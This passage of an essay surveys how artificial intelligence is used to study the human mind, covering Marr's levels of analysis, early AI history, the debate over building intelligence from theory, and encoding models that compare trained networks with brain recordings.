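# Artificial intelligence as an instrument for studying the human mind

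## Artificial systems as tools, models and theories of the mind

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, following a conversation or proving a theorem. Since the 1940s, some of the people who build these machines have hoped to learn from them how the human mind works. For nearly as long, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about what, if anything, people can learn about the mind from a machine that does some of the same things.

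Many AI researchers are not trying to study the human mind. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, divides the field into scientists, who want a machine that could think like a human, and technologists, who want to solve a hard problem by any method that works. Davies and Francis (2013), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Research Methods in Cognitive Science*, draw nearly the same distinction between "Psychological AI" and "Engineering AI", and estimate that engineering makes up the large majority of the field. But the builder's purpose matters less than how researchers use the system, because psychologists now routinely run experiments on commercial products.

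### Three uses of a machine

A psychologist studying memory reads out twenty words and asks volunteers to write down as many as they can. People usually recall the first few and the last few better than the ones in the middle, and the psychologist wants to know why.

An AI system could serve in this study as an *instrument of discovery*, a tool for finding facts or theories about something else, as a telescope is for studying stars. The psychologist collects a million trials, trains a program to predict which word each volunteer will write next, and looks at which information its predictions depend on. This doesn't require believing that the program remembers anything. If the predictions get much better once the program's input includes the length of the pause before each word, that is a new fact about people, which the psychologist can check on other volunteers.

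Or the system could be a *scientific model*, which researchers study in place of a person because they think the two share some structure or behaviour. The psychologist gives the list to the machine. If it also does worst in the middle, the psychologist can give it ten thousand more lists in an afternoon, or delete one of its parts and see how the curve changes. Every conclusion about people then depends on whether the machine and the person do share the relevant structure. If the machine loses the middle words because of some quirk in how it stores text, the experiments only show how that quirk works.

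The third use is to test a *theory of intelligence*, a general account of what an intelligent system must compute and why, stated before any system is built. A psychologist might start with the idea that a memory with limited room should keep whatever it is most likely to need again, then build a machine to find out what that idea implies for recalling a list of twenty words. If the machine recalls the middle words as well as the rest, something is wrong with the theory or with the way the psychologist turned it into a machine. If it recalls them less well, as people do, the theory has passed a test and offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the machine.

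These uses are easy to confuse because one experiment can serve several of them. Ong (2024) makes the same point in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, using slightly different categories for the research on language models. For example, a researcher might offer a model a choice and record its answer. One study could use that answer to draw a conclusion about the model, another about what any system could learn from text alone, and a third about how people would choose. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the answer does not establish.

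### Neural networks and language models

Most systems in the current argument are *neural networks*, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength (or "weight") of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. In symbols, the output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *f* is a simple fixed function.

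Artificial neural networks began as a description of the brain. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that each brain cell is a logical device that is either on or off, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its weights according to whether its predictions were right.

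This adjustment is called "training". In a simple case, a single unit multiplies its input by one weight. The weight starts at 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The output is 1, which is too low, so the training program raises the weight a little, say to 0.9, and the output rises to 1.8. The error is now smaller, so the next step is smaller too. It takes the weight to 1.14 and the output to 2.28, and further rounds bring the weight closer to 1.5. A real network has millions or billions of weights in many layers, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed to an error in the output. Backpropagation, a method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made famous in 1986, calculates this layer by layer, working backwards from the output.

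A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Any passage can serve as training material. The training program hides what comes next, and the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The lower the probability it gave the correct one, the larger the error. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

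Engineers specify how a network's units are arranged, how its error is measured and how its weights change. They do not write in rules about verbs or facts such as the capital of France. Whatever procedure the trained network follows to make a verb agree with its subject is spread across a vast table of numbers that no person chose, so even the engineers have to investigate the network to find out what that procedure is. An older kind of program contained its author's theory, but a trained network does not, which is a large part of why people disagree about what it can explain.

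Researchers also disagree about how closely artificial neural networks resemble brains. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems, and the same article reports that a modern network needs between five and eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. A network therefore can't be read as a wiring diagram of the brain. It may still resemble the brain in some more abstract way, but that claim requires a way to specify the kind of resemblance.

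### Marr's levels of analysis

The usual way to analyze a machine that processes information comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers. Marr (1982) held that one must understand any such machine at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

The top level is what the machine does and why. The register adds. Why addition, and not multiplication? Because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

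- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying something and returning it for a refund leaves the shopper where they started.

Marr calls it a theorem that these four conditions define addition. That is slightly too strong, since cubing the prices, adding the cubes and taking the cube root also meets all four, but his method is still clear. He works out what the task requires, then shows that the operation meets those requirements. He calls this the computational theory.

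The next level down describes how the machine represents the numbers and the procedure, or algorithm, it uses to work on them. The register might use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. It might also use binary, in which thirty-seven is 100101, and then the details of the procedure change. The choice of representation can make an operation easier or harder. Multiplication, for example, is hard in Roman numerals. The lowest level is the physical device, and different devices can run the same algorithm. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays unbeatable noughts and crosses by a standard method.

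For Marr, the levels are only loosely connected, so settling one leaves a wide choice at the others. A *mechanism* is a system's parts and the interactions through which they produce its behaviour. *Multiple realisability* is the possibility that quite different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Some AI researchers saw this possibility as an opportunity. The essay *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* gives the discipline's basic goal as understanding intelligent processes independently of their physical realisation, which makes sense only if the same process can occur in different materials. Critics of AI as a model of the mind see multiple realisability as a problem instead.

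Marr's own work shows how experiments can help distinguish between algorithms that serve the same computational theory. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two such algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the left eye's image with the right eye's to recover depth. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first (1976) and suggested that it uses something like the second (1979). Different algorithms, Marr observed, tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need, so two systems that agree whenever they succeed may still make different mistakes.

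### Understanding by building, 1943 to 1990

In the same year as McCulloch and Pitts, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that thinking is a kind of modelling. He suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and can use it to try out an action without risking it, as an engineer tests a bridge on paper before sending a train over it. He defined a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as tides do. Craik added that every working model must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates, and he wanted mechanical theories of the mind tested until it was clear exactly where they failed.

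LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* describes the robot "tortoises" that William Grey Walter built from 1948 onwards, each with two radio tubes, a light sensor, a touch sensor and two motors. These few parts let a tortoise explore a dim room, work its way round obstacles and circle a lamp without hitting it. In front of a mirror it jigged about, drawn by the reflection of its own light. Grey Walter remarked that in an animal, an observer might take this for a sign of self-awareness. The tortoises showed that a simple machine can behave in complex ways, and that observers can read too much into such behaviour.

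Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went after something more obviously mental. In the 1950s, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote programs that proved theorems in logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) concluded that simple processes, suitably organised, are enough to solve problems and that "nothing more need be added". They admitted that they could not yet compare the program with people in detail, since the available human subjects had worked on somewhat different problems. The comparison came with their next program, the General Problem Solver, which looked for a difference between the expression it had and the one it wanted, then searched for a rule that would reduce that difference. Newell and Simon had people do similar problems while thinking aloud, and set the transcript beside the program's record of its own steps. This asks much more of a program than the right answer does, since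 the false starts have to match too. (Newell later wanted a single theory for the whole of cognition.)

Davies and Francis, following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, say that a correlation between a model's output and human data establishes only "weak equivalence", and that separate experiments are needed to show that the model works by the same processes as people. They still value a working program as proof that a theory can run, which many theories on paper lack. Ong notes that if a machine manages a task, its ingredients are sufficient for the task, though perhaps not necessary. But if it fails, little follows about what the task requires, because a newer machine may succeed with the same kind of ingredients.

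The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave the classic account of why building is attractive in spite of this. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary carts with light sensors in front and motors behind. If each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, so that more light means more speed, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the cart swerves away. If the wires are crossed, the cart charges at the lamp. According to *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020), Braitenberg expected onlookers to call the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. Someone who had only watched the carts would have trouble guessing that they differ only in two crossed wires, and Braitenberg thought that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity. He described invention as downhill and analysis as uphill, meaning that inventing a mechanism is easier than analysing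 one. Effort is not the only obstacle to analysis. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he wrote that nobody can determine the hidden mechanism without opening the box, since "there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior".

Someone who builds a cart that behaves like a moth has only one candidate explanation of the moth. Smart quotes the cognitive scientists Marco Mirolli and Domenico Parisi, who say it is possible, but by no means certain, that the two work on the same principles. Braitenberg did at least understand his own carts, because he had put everything into them himself.

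The connectionists of the 1980s gave up that advantage. *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* features the research group of David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Hinton at the University of California, San Diego. They pictured the brain as a huge network in which one pattern of firing sets off another, and they trained networks to do psychological tasks. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland published a network that learned English past tenses. Children often say "went" at first, later say "goed", and then return to "went". Psychologists had taken the error as evidence that the child has found a rule. The network's performance dipped in a similar way, though no such rule had been written into it. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the training schedule caused the dip. The network had first been trained on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on several hundred more, most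 of them regular, added all at once. Children do not meet new verbs so suddenly, so if Pinker and Prince were right, the network had reproduced the children's curve for a reason that does not apply to children.

### Miller's diagnosis and the four positions

In *Has Artificial Intelligence Contributed to an Understanding of the Human Mind?* (1978), Laurence Miller argued that the debate about AI and psychology kept repeating itself because quarrels over particular topics, such as language or mental imagery, hid a disagreement about what a scientific psychology should look like. Critics of AI believed that psychology already had many acceptable theories and needed to find out which were true, so a program that yielded no testable theory was no contribution. Supporters believed that psychology had no adequate theories yet, so it was pointless to worry about testing them. Each side assumed that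 the other's premise was wrong without trying to refute it. Miller thought they should argue directly about which methods had the best chance of solving psychology's main problems.

The old complaint that AI gave experimenters nothing to test is out of date, because a trained network can yield numerical predictions for almost any experiment. Researchers still dispute what counts as an explanation, and four positions have serious defenders. Some want to build a machine from a theory of intelligence and compare the machine with the brain. Others treat already trained neural networks as models of the brain, largely because the networks' internal activity predicts recordings of brain activity. A third group uses AI only as an instrument, to search human data for theories that people can then read and test. Sceptics answer that an AI system is an engineered product, and that its success at a human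 task is no evidence that humans do the task in the same way.

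## The proposal to build intelligence from a theory and compare it with the brain

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, is the best-known advocate of building a machine to compare it with the mind. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025), Fridman asks him what makes humans special. Hassabis mentions philosophy, thought experiments and experiments on real brains, then says the best way to find out would be to build "a kind of intelligent artifact" and see how it differs from the human mind. He suspects the differences would include something special about people, though he allows that there may be nothing.

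Hassabis has held some version of this view for years. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he traced it to playing chess as a child, which got him "thinking about thinking". In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) wrote only that distilling intelligence into an algorithm and comparing it with the brain "might yield insights" into creativity, dreams and perhaps one day consciousness, but by 2025 Hassabis ranked the comparison above experiments on brains.

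Later that year, on Google DeepMind: The Podcast, he described the artefact as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which researchers would use as a simulation of the mind. Anything the real mind had that the simulation lacked might be what is special about people. But in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. A machine that met this definition would be creative, so any remaining difference would have to be in how the brain works or in what it feels like to be a person.

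Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist at Stanford who studies brains and neural networks, cares less about a finished machine. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) predicts that "our child will become our teacher" and calls for a single science to explain how intelligence arises in both kinds of network.

One of his examples is the puzzle of why training a network doesn't get stuck. A network's error depends on its weights roughly as height depends on position in a landscape, and training moves downhill, so it could stop in the first valley it reaches. But a flat spot is the bottom of a valley only if the ground rises in every direction, and a large network has billions of directions. As a crude approximation, assume each direction has an even chance of going up. With two directions, one flat spot in four is a valley. With a hundred, fewer than one in a million trillion trillion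 is. High in the landscape there is nearly always a way down, and the real valleys lie near the bottom. This reasoning doesn't depend on transistors, so it would apply equally to brains if they learn by reducing an error across many synapses.

Hassabis and Ganguli also differ over what counts as understanding. Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that if you can simulate something, you have in some sense understood it. Ganguli follows the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a system when they can say something about how it will behave without solving its equations. By that standard, people could build a perfect simulation of the mind and still understand very little about it.

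### Four premises

Neither of them sets the argument out in steps, but the case for starting from a theory seems to need four premises:

1. Building a machine from a theory tests whether the theory is sufficient to produce intelligence.
2. A builder who starts from a theory knows what each part of the machine is for.
3. Researchers can observe and alter a machine without limit.
4. Whatever still differs between the machine and the brain is informative.

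Building a program can test whether a mechanism is sufficient for an ability, because a program has to be definite. Hassabis and colleagues complain that psychologists and neuroscientists often have only vague notions of the mechanisms behind the concepts they study. A working machine can also refute a claim that something is necessary. Hassabis told Fridman that he once expected a system to need to act in the real world or a simulated one to learn intuitive physics, such as what happens to a glass pushed off a table. Some neuroscientists hold similar theories. Then Veo 3, DeepMind's video generator, learned to produce convincing liquids and reflections from videos. If that counts as intuitive physics, acting isn't necessary for learning it.

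But children do push glasses off tables, and Veo's success doesn't show that they learn nothing from it. A design can be sufficient for a task without being the one the brain uses. The usual reply is that hard tasks have few solutions, so systems that master them will tend to be alike, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Someone who builds a learning machine from a theory of learning knows why the learning machinery is there, but not what the machine has learned. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score, is an example. It stores some of its experience and trains on it again later. The idea came from neuroscience. When a rat rests after running a maze, its brain repeats the sequence of activity from the run, and Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, report that interfering with this replay makes the animal perform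 worse afterwards. DQN's designers included replay because it gets more learning out of each experience and stops long runs of similar frames from destabilising the training. They can't explain any single weight in this way, because training set the weights.

The most obvious advantage of a machine over a brain is that an experimenter can read every unit, delete any of them and run the same trial again. Neuroscientists record from thousands of neurons in an animal, while the human brain has about a hundred billion. Hassabis and colleagues call the AI researcher's position "enviable". But The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that knowing all of ChatGPT's connections has not brought any immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

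The difficulty with studying the differences is that there are so many. Ganguli notes that a brain runs on 20 watts, while training a language model can take tens of megawatts, about a million times more. He suspects the cause is digital computation itself, which uses energy to make every step fast and reliable. Brains get reliable results from steps that are slow and often fail. This is a good hypothesis, and it came from a comparison. But the size of the gap depends on whether one compares power or total energy. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, while a training run at 20 megawatts for three months uses about 44,000, or some twelve thousand times as much.

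A difference in behaviour is even harder to interpret, because it might come from the hardware, the learning rule, the training data, the lack of a body or something nobody has thought of. Choosing among these explanations takes experiments, many of them on brains. For example, researchers must know what dreaming does for people before they can tell whether a machine lacks it. The comparison therefore can't replace neuroscience, because it depends on what neuroscience finds out about the brain.

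Hassabis himself sees a difficulty in applying the proposal to consciousness. He told Fridman that people assume others are conscious partly because others behave like them and partly because others are made of the same material. A silicon machine could share only the behaviour.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Hassabis's stronger claim, that building intelligence would be more informative than experiments on brains, depends partly on how much those experiments can reveal. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and mapped all the wiring between its 3,510 transistors.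 They used this map to write a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire at every moment.

Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulated chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They had about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of play and could interfere with any part of the chip.

They also knew how the processor works, which computer science students learn as undergraduates. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit consists of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Would the methods of neuroscience lead anyone towards this account?

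The first analysis examined the chip's wiring diagram. In earlier work, Jonas and Kording had taken an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections and applied it to one region of the chip. It found several "types" of transistor, including some that hold information in time with the chip's clock and some that control particular stores of numbers. These groupings reflect real differences in what the transistors do, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groupings don't reveal the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

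Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neurologists study what patients can no longer do after brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, and are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call their own finding "grossly misleading", since a careless investigator could conclude from it that a particular transistor is responsible for Donkey Kong.

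They then treated each transistor's switching as if it were the firing of a neuron, and examined what it responded to, how it correlated with other transistors, and which parts seemed to influence which. They also analysed the average activity of whole regions. Many of the measurements looked surprisingly like measurements from brains, but none of them revealed the hierarchy that the students learn.

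The chip is an unfair stand-in for a brain in some ways. It has no randomness and can't reorganise itself after damage, and each game uses much of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors might have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one process, though even their simplest tasks involve many. The experiment therefore shows that these methods can fail with perfect data, not that they always do. Jonas and Kording recommend testing a method on a machine whose workings are already known before trusting it on a brain.

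The result supports starting from a theory. Engineers understand the 6502 because other engineers designed it from a theory of computation, and students learn that theory before they look at the transistors. But the result also weakens the proposal's claim that unlimited access is the great advantage of studying machines. Jonas and Kording had that access and, without the theory, learned almost nothing about how the chip works.

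### Which way the ideas travelled

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argues that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain but that ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". He says researchers can't read a principle off a recording, because they have to decide what kind of structure to look for. The concepts they use to decide have usually come from outside biology. Neuroscientists took their models of efficient coding from information theory and their models of memory from statistical mechanics.

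Gershman and Hassabis disagree most clearly over two inventions. One is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Hassabis and colleagues trace several of its operations to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 recordings from the visual cortex. Gershman went back to the 1959 paper and found that each cell responded to light in its own patch of the visual field, but the patches differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees in width. These data contradict the assumption that the filters are identical, yet that assumption made the networks practical, because a network that reuses one filter everywhere has far fewer weights to learn.

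The other is temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns from changes in its own successive predictions without waiting for the final reward. Hassabis and colleagues call its development "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal conditioning. Gershman notes that its inventors, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, drew on largely the same animal data in their 1981 paper on conditioning and their 1990 chapter, but used temporal-difference learning only in the chapter. Between the two, they had worked out the structure of the problem that a learner faces. Gershman argues that if the data had been enough to inspire the method, they would have had it in 1981. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons behave much as the method predicts, which is the best example of a theory developed for machines being applied to the brain.

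There is also evidence that neuroscience has helped AI. DQN's replay came from the study of memory, and the random firing of neurons inspired dropout, a technique that switches off some of a network's units at random during training. Zador and colleagues (2023), whom Gershman quotes, call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and therefore want more investment in it. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, attributes deep learning's success to features of biological networks, but concedes that the way deep learning propagates errors is biologically implausible.

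The case has become harder to make since 2017, when engineers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Transmitter describes how little this design resembles a brain. A transformer has no loops to carry activity from one moment to the next, and it marks word order by attaching a position to each word. Its "attention" requires multiplying one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons to do.

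The disagreement is partly about what counts as inspiration. Gershman grants that the brain loosely inspired AI, and Hassabis and colleagues grant that neuroscience has rarely supplied a finished solution. They agree that useful ideas have passed from AI to the study of the brain, which is the direction that matters for understanding people.

Still, borrowing from the brain makes a later comparison with it less informative. Gershman thinks the best sign of a good algorithm is convergence, when engineers propose one and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain. Convergence is impressive only if the engineers didn't get the algorithm from the brain, so a resemblance is weaker evidence when DeepMind has copied more.

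In this history, engineers supplied hypotheses and neuroscientists found out which ones held, so it does not show that building machines has taught us more than neuroscience has. Even the most striking results that Ganguli describes are joint work. They come from "digital twins", which are models fitted to recordings of neural activity. A twin of the retina predicted the retina's response to natural videos and reproduced the results of two decades of experiments. Researchers used a twin of an epileptic brain to find signals that controlled the strength of seizures, first in the model and then in the real brain. These twins succeeded, but each started from recordings, not from a theory of intelligence. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, warns that success in fitting networks to ever larger datasets must not distract researchers from finding out how the brain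 works.

### Candidate theories of intelligence

Reward maximisation is the simplest of several theories one could start from. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that abilities such as perception, memory and language develop because they help an agent get reward. For example, a squirrel that is good at getting food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and cope with other squirrels. Formally, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where the *r*'s are successive rewards and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theory's weakness is that almost any behaviour maximises something, so it excludes little until someone specifies the reward and how the agent learns.

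Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, does without a separate reward. He proposes that living things act and perceive so as to minimise free energy, a quantity that combines how surprising an observation is with how far the creature's beliefs are from the best ones it could hold:

*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*

Here *p*(*o*) is the probability that the creature's model of the world assigned to the observation *o*, and *D* measures the error in the creature's beliefs. Suppose an animal thinks there is an even chance that a predator is near. It expects to hear rustling 80% of the time if there is one and 20% of the time if there isn't, so the overall probability of rustling is 0.5. It hears a rustle. If it goes on thinking the chances are even, its free energy is about 0.92. If it raises the probability of a predator to 80%, as it should, *D* falls to zero and free energy to 0.69. After that, the animal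 can reduce its free energy only by learning a better model or by acting, perhaps by moving somewhere with fewer rustles.

On this account, an animal eats because its model leads it to expect to be well fed, and hunger is a surprise. Critics object that the theory can accommodate any behaviour with a suitable choice of expectations, which is close to the complaint about reward. Friston's supporters reply that the principle is a mathematical framework, and that researchers should test specific proposals within it. One of these is predictive coding, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and passes on only the errors. Hassabis and colleagues report that networks closely related to this idea can approximate backpropagation using only information available at each connection. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that a brain couldn't do anything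 like backpropagation.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, bases his theory on anatomy. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, looks much the same all over, and Hawkins takes it to consist of many thousands of similar columns that all do the same job. He suggests that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its input lies on the object. A person can identify a cup after several touches with one fingertip, or in one grasp with five, because the fingertips' columns in effect vote on what the object is. Hawkins expects the columns to track location much as grid cells do. These cells, found in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Hassabis and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that found signs of a similar code while people sorted abstract categories, but they say the claim needs much more work.

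Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, proposed a design in 2022 that centres on a world model, a module that predicts what will happen next. A second module estimates how bad each outcome would be, and a third searches for the actions that lead to the least bad outcomes. The world model predicts an abstract summary of the next scene and leaves out unpredictable details. For example, a system watching a tree in the wind doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf. This world model is close to the small-scale model that Craik described in 1943.

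Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s, describes how the parts of a mind communicate. In the theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously at the same time and compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes, and Baars identifies this broadcast with conscious awareness. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist, used the theory to build IDA, a program that negotiated new postings with US Navy sailors by email. IDA showed that a machine can use a workspace of this kind, but it did not show that doing so makes a machine conscious.

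These theories are partly compatible. In Marr's terms, reward and free energy concern what the system computes and why. Hawkins's theory extends to the physical parts, while LeCun's and Baars's are mostly about how to organise the processing. One could build a machine with a world model and a workspace and train it to maximise reward. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) notes similarities between its own proposal and Friston's, LeCun's and a recent architecture of Sutton's. If such a machine succeeded, its success could be taken as evidence for several theories. For comparison with the brain, Hawkins's theory has the advantage of being easy to falsify. Neuroscientists can look for location signals in every part of the neocortex, and failing to find them would count against the theory.

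### Whether theory produced the leading systems

Sutton has also given the best-known reason for engineers to be wary of theories about how people think. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay, he reviews seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly built their beliefs about human thinking into their systems. This helped for a while but then held them back, and general methods that could exploit more computing power overtook their systems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching an enormous number of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that engineers should build in only methods that can discover those contents, chiefly search and learning.

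Today's leading systems fit this description better than any of the candidate theories. They begin as transformers that learn to predict text, and further training then rewards them for good answers. Ganguli says that their abilities emerged in an "incredibly nonintuitive and implicit manner" as engineers scaled up the networks, the data and the computing power. Researchers found by measurement that performance improves regularly with scale, and a theoretical explanation of how language models improve with more data has come only recently. Hassabis said in late 2025 that Google DeepMind put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation. He and Manyika discuss whether scaling alone would produce AGI, which Hassabis calls an open empirical question. With a complete theory of intelligence, researchers could answer it without running the experiment.

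Of the candidate theories, reward maximisation has the best claim to have contributed to language models, since engineers use reinforcement learning as part of training them. The training also resembles Friston's theory. The error that a language model learns to reduce is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the next piece of text, and the same measure of surprise appears in free energy. But engineers arrived at this measure from the statistics of text, not from a theory of living things. LeCun offers his design as an alternative to language models, and Hawkins's columns and Baars's workspace played no evident part in their design.

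Sutton's lesson is about what works in engineering. Even if engineers do well to leave knowledge out of a machine, evolution may have built a good deal of it into a newborn's brain. The lesson also doesn't rule out theory, since a general account of learning would be a theory of intelligence too. But it does undermine the hope that a successful machine will come with an explanation of its parts, since the successful machines are trained networks.

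## The case for trained neural networks as models of the brain

Some neuroscientists think a trained network can explain something about a brain even though nobody built a theory into it. Daniel Yamins, now at Stanford, and James DiCarlo of MIT developed an approach to modelling vision called goal-driven modelling. They choose a brain area, decide what job it does and train a network to do the same job. Then they compare the activity inside the network with recordings from the area. If the two match, they have a model that responds to any new image. They can also propose that the area works as it does because it has to do that job.

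Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, treat neural networks as a language for stating theories of the brain. Someone who thinks that vision depends on feedback connections can train one network with feedback and one without, and see which fits brain recordings better. The same method can test hypotheses about what a brain area is optimised for. *STSBench* describes how researchers compared a network trained to recognise actions in videos with one trained to estimate the viewer's own movement. They concluded that the dorsal stream, a visual pathway, is optimised for estimating self-movement.

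Networks also fail in ways that people don't. For example, a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a network misidentify it. Some critics think such failures refute the networks as models of vision. Doerig and colleagues take them as a sign that the networks lack some mechanism that a better model should include. They appeal to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists rarely abandon a whole research programme over one failed prediction. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. Lakatos judged a programme by whether it keeps producing new predictions, some of which come true. Doerig and colleagues call their own programme "highly progressive" by this standard. The standard is lenient because any particular network can fail a test without refuting the programme.

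### Encoding models and brain scores

The usual way to compare a network with a brain is to fit an *encoding model*, a statistical mapping that predicts recorded brain activity from the network's internal activity. For language, the procedure goes like this:

1. Volunteers read a set of sentences while researchers record their brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the commonest method, tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.
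2. The researchers feed the same sentences to the network and record the activity of every unit in one of its layers.
3. Using most of the sentences, they fit a linear regression. For each voxel, this finds a weight for every unit, so that the weighted sum of the units' activity comes as close as possible to the voxel's response.
4. They fix those weights, predict the voxel's responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation between predictions and recordings.
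5. They divide that correlation by the *noise ceiling*, the best correlation that any model could reach given how variable the recordings are. The result is the *brain score*.

Researchers test the mapping on held-out sentences because a layer can have more units than there are sentences, and a regression with that many predictors can fit almost any data it is trained on. They keep the mapping linear because a more flexible one could itself compute features of the sentences, and the researchers would no longer be testing the network.

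Suppose a layer has only two units, with activities *a* and *b*, and the regression estimates a voxel's response as about 2*a* + *b*. For four held-out sentences, *a* is 0, 1, 2 and 3, while *b* is always 2. The model predicts responses of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the scanner records 3, 2, 5 and 4. The predictions are too spread out, but that doesn't affect the correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Here it is 0.6. If the noise ceiling is 0.75, the brain score is 0.6 ÷ 0.75, or 80%.

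Some researchers report the share of variance explained, which means squaring both numbers before dividing. The same result then becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.5625, or 64%. Percentages from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

Researchers can also estimate the ceiling in more than one way. If a monkey sees the same image dozens of times, they can measure how much its response varies between showings. When people read each sentence only once or a few times, researchers can instead measure how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. The second method treats anything peculiar to that person as noise, so a model can reach the ceiling without capturing what makes one brain different from another.

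### Monkey vision and human language

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and boats, in varied positions against unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and from 128 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of its input.

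They also generated nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks. They picked some at random, tuned some to sort the images into categories, and tuned the rest to predict the responses of the monkeys' neurons. In every group, the networks that sorted better also tended to predict the responses better. The correlation was 0.55 for the random networks and 0.78 for those tuned to sort, although that tuning used no brain data. The best of the sorting networks predicted the responses as well as the networks tuned to do so.

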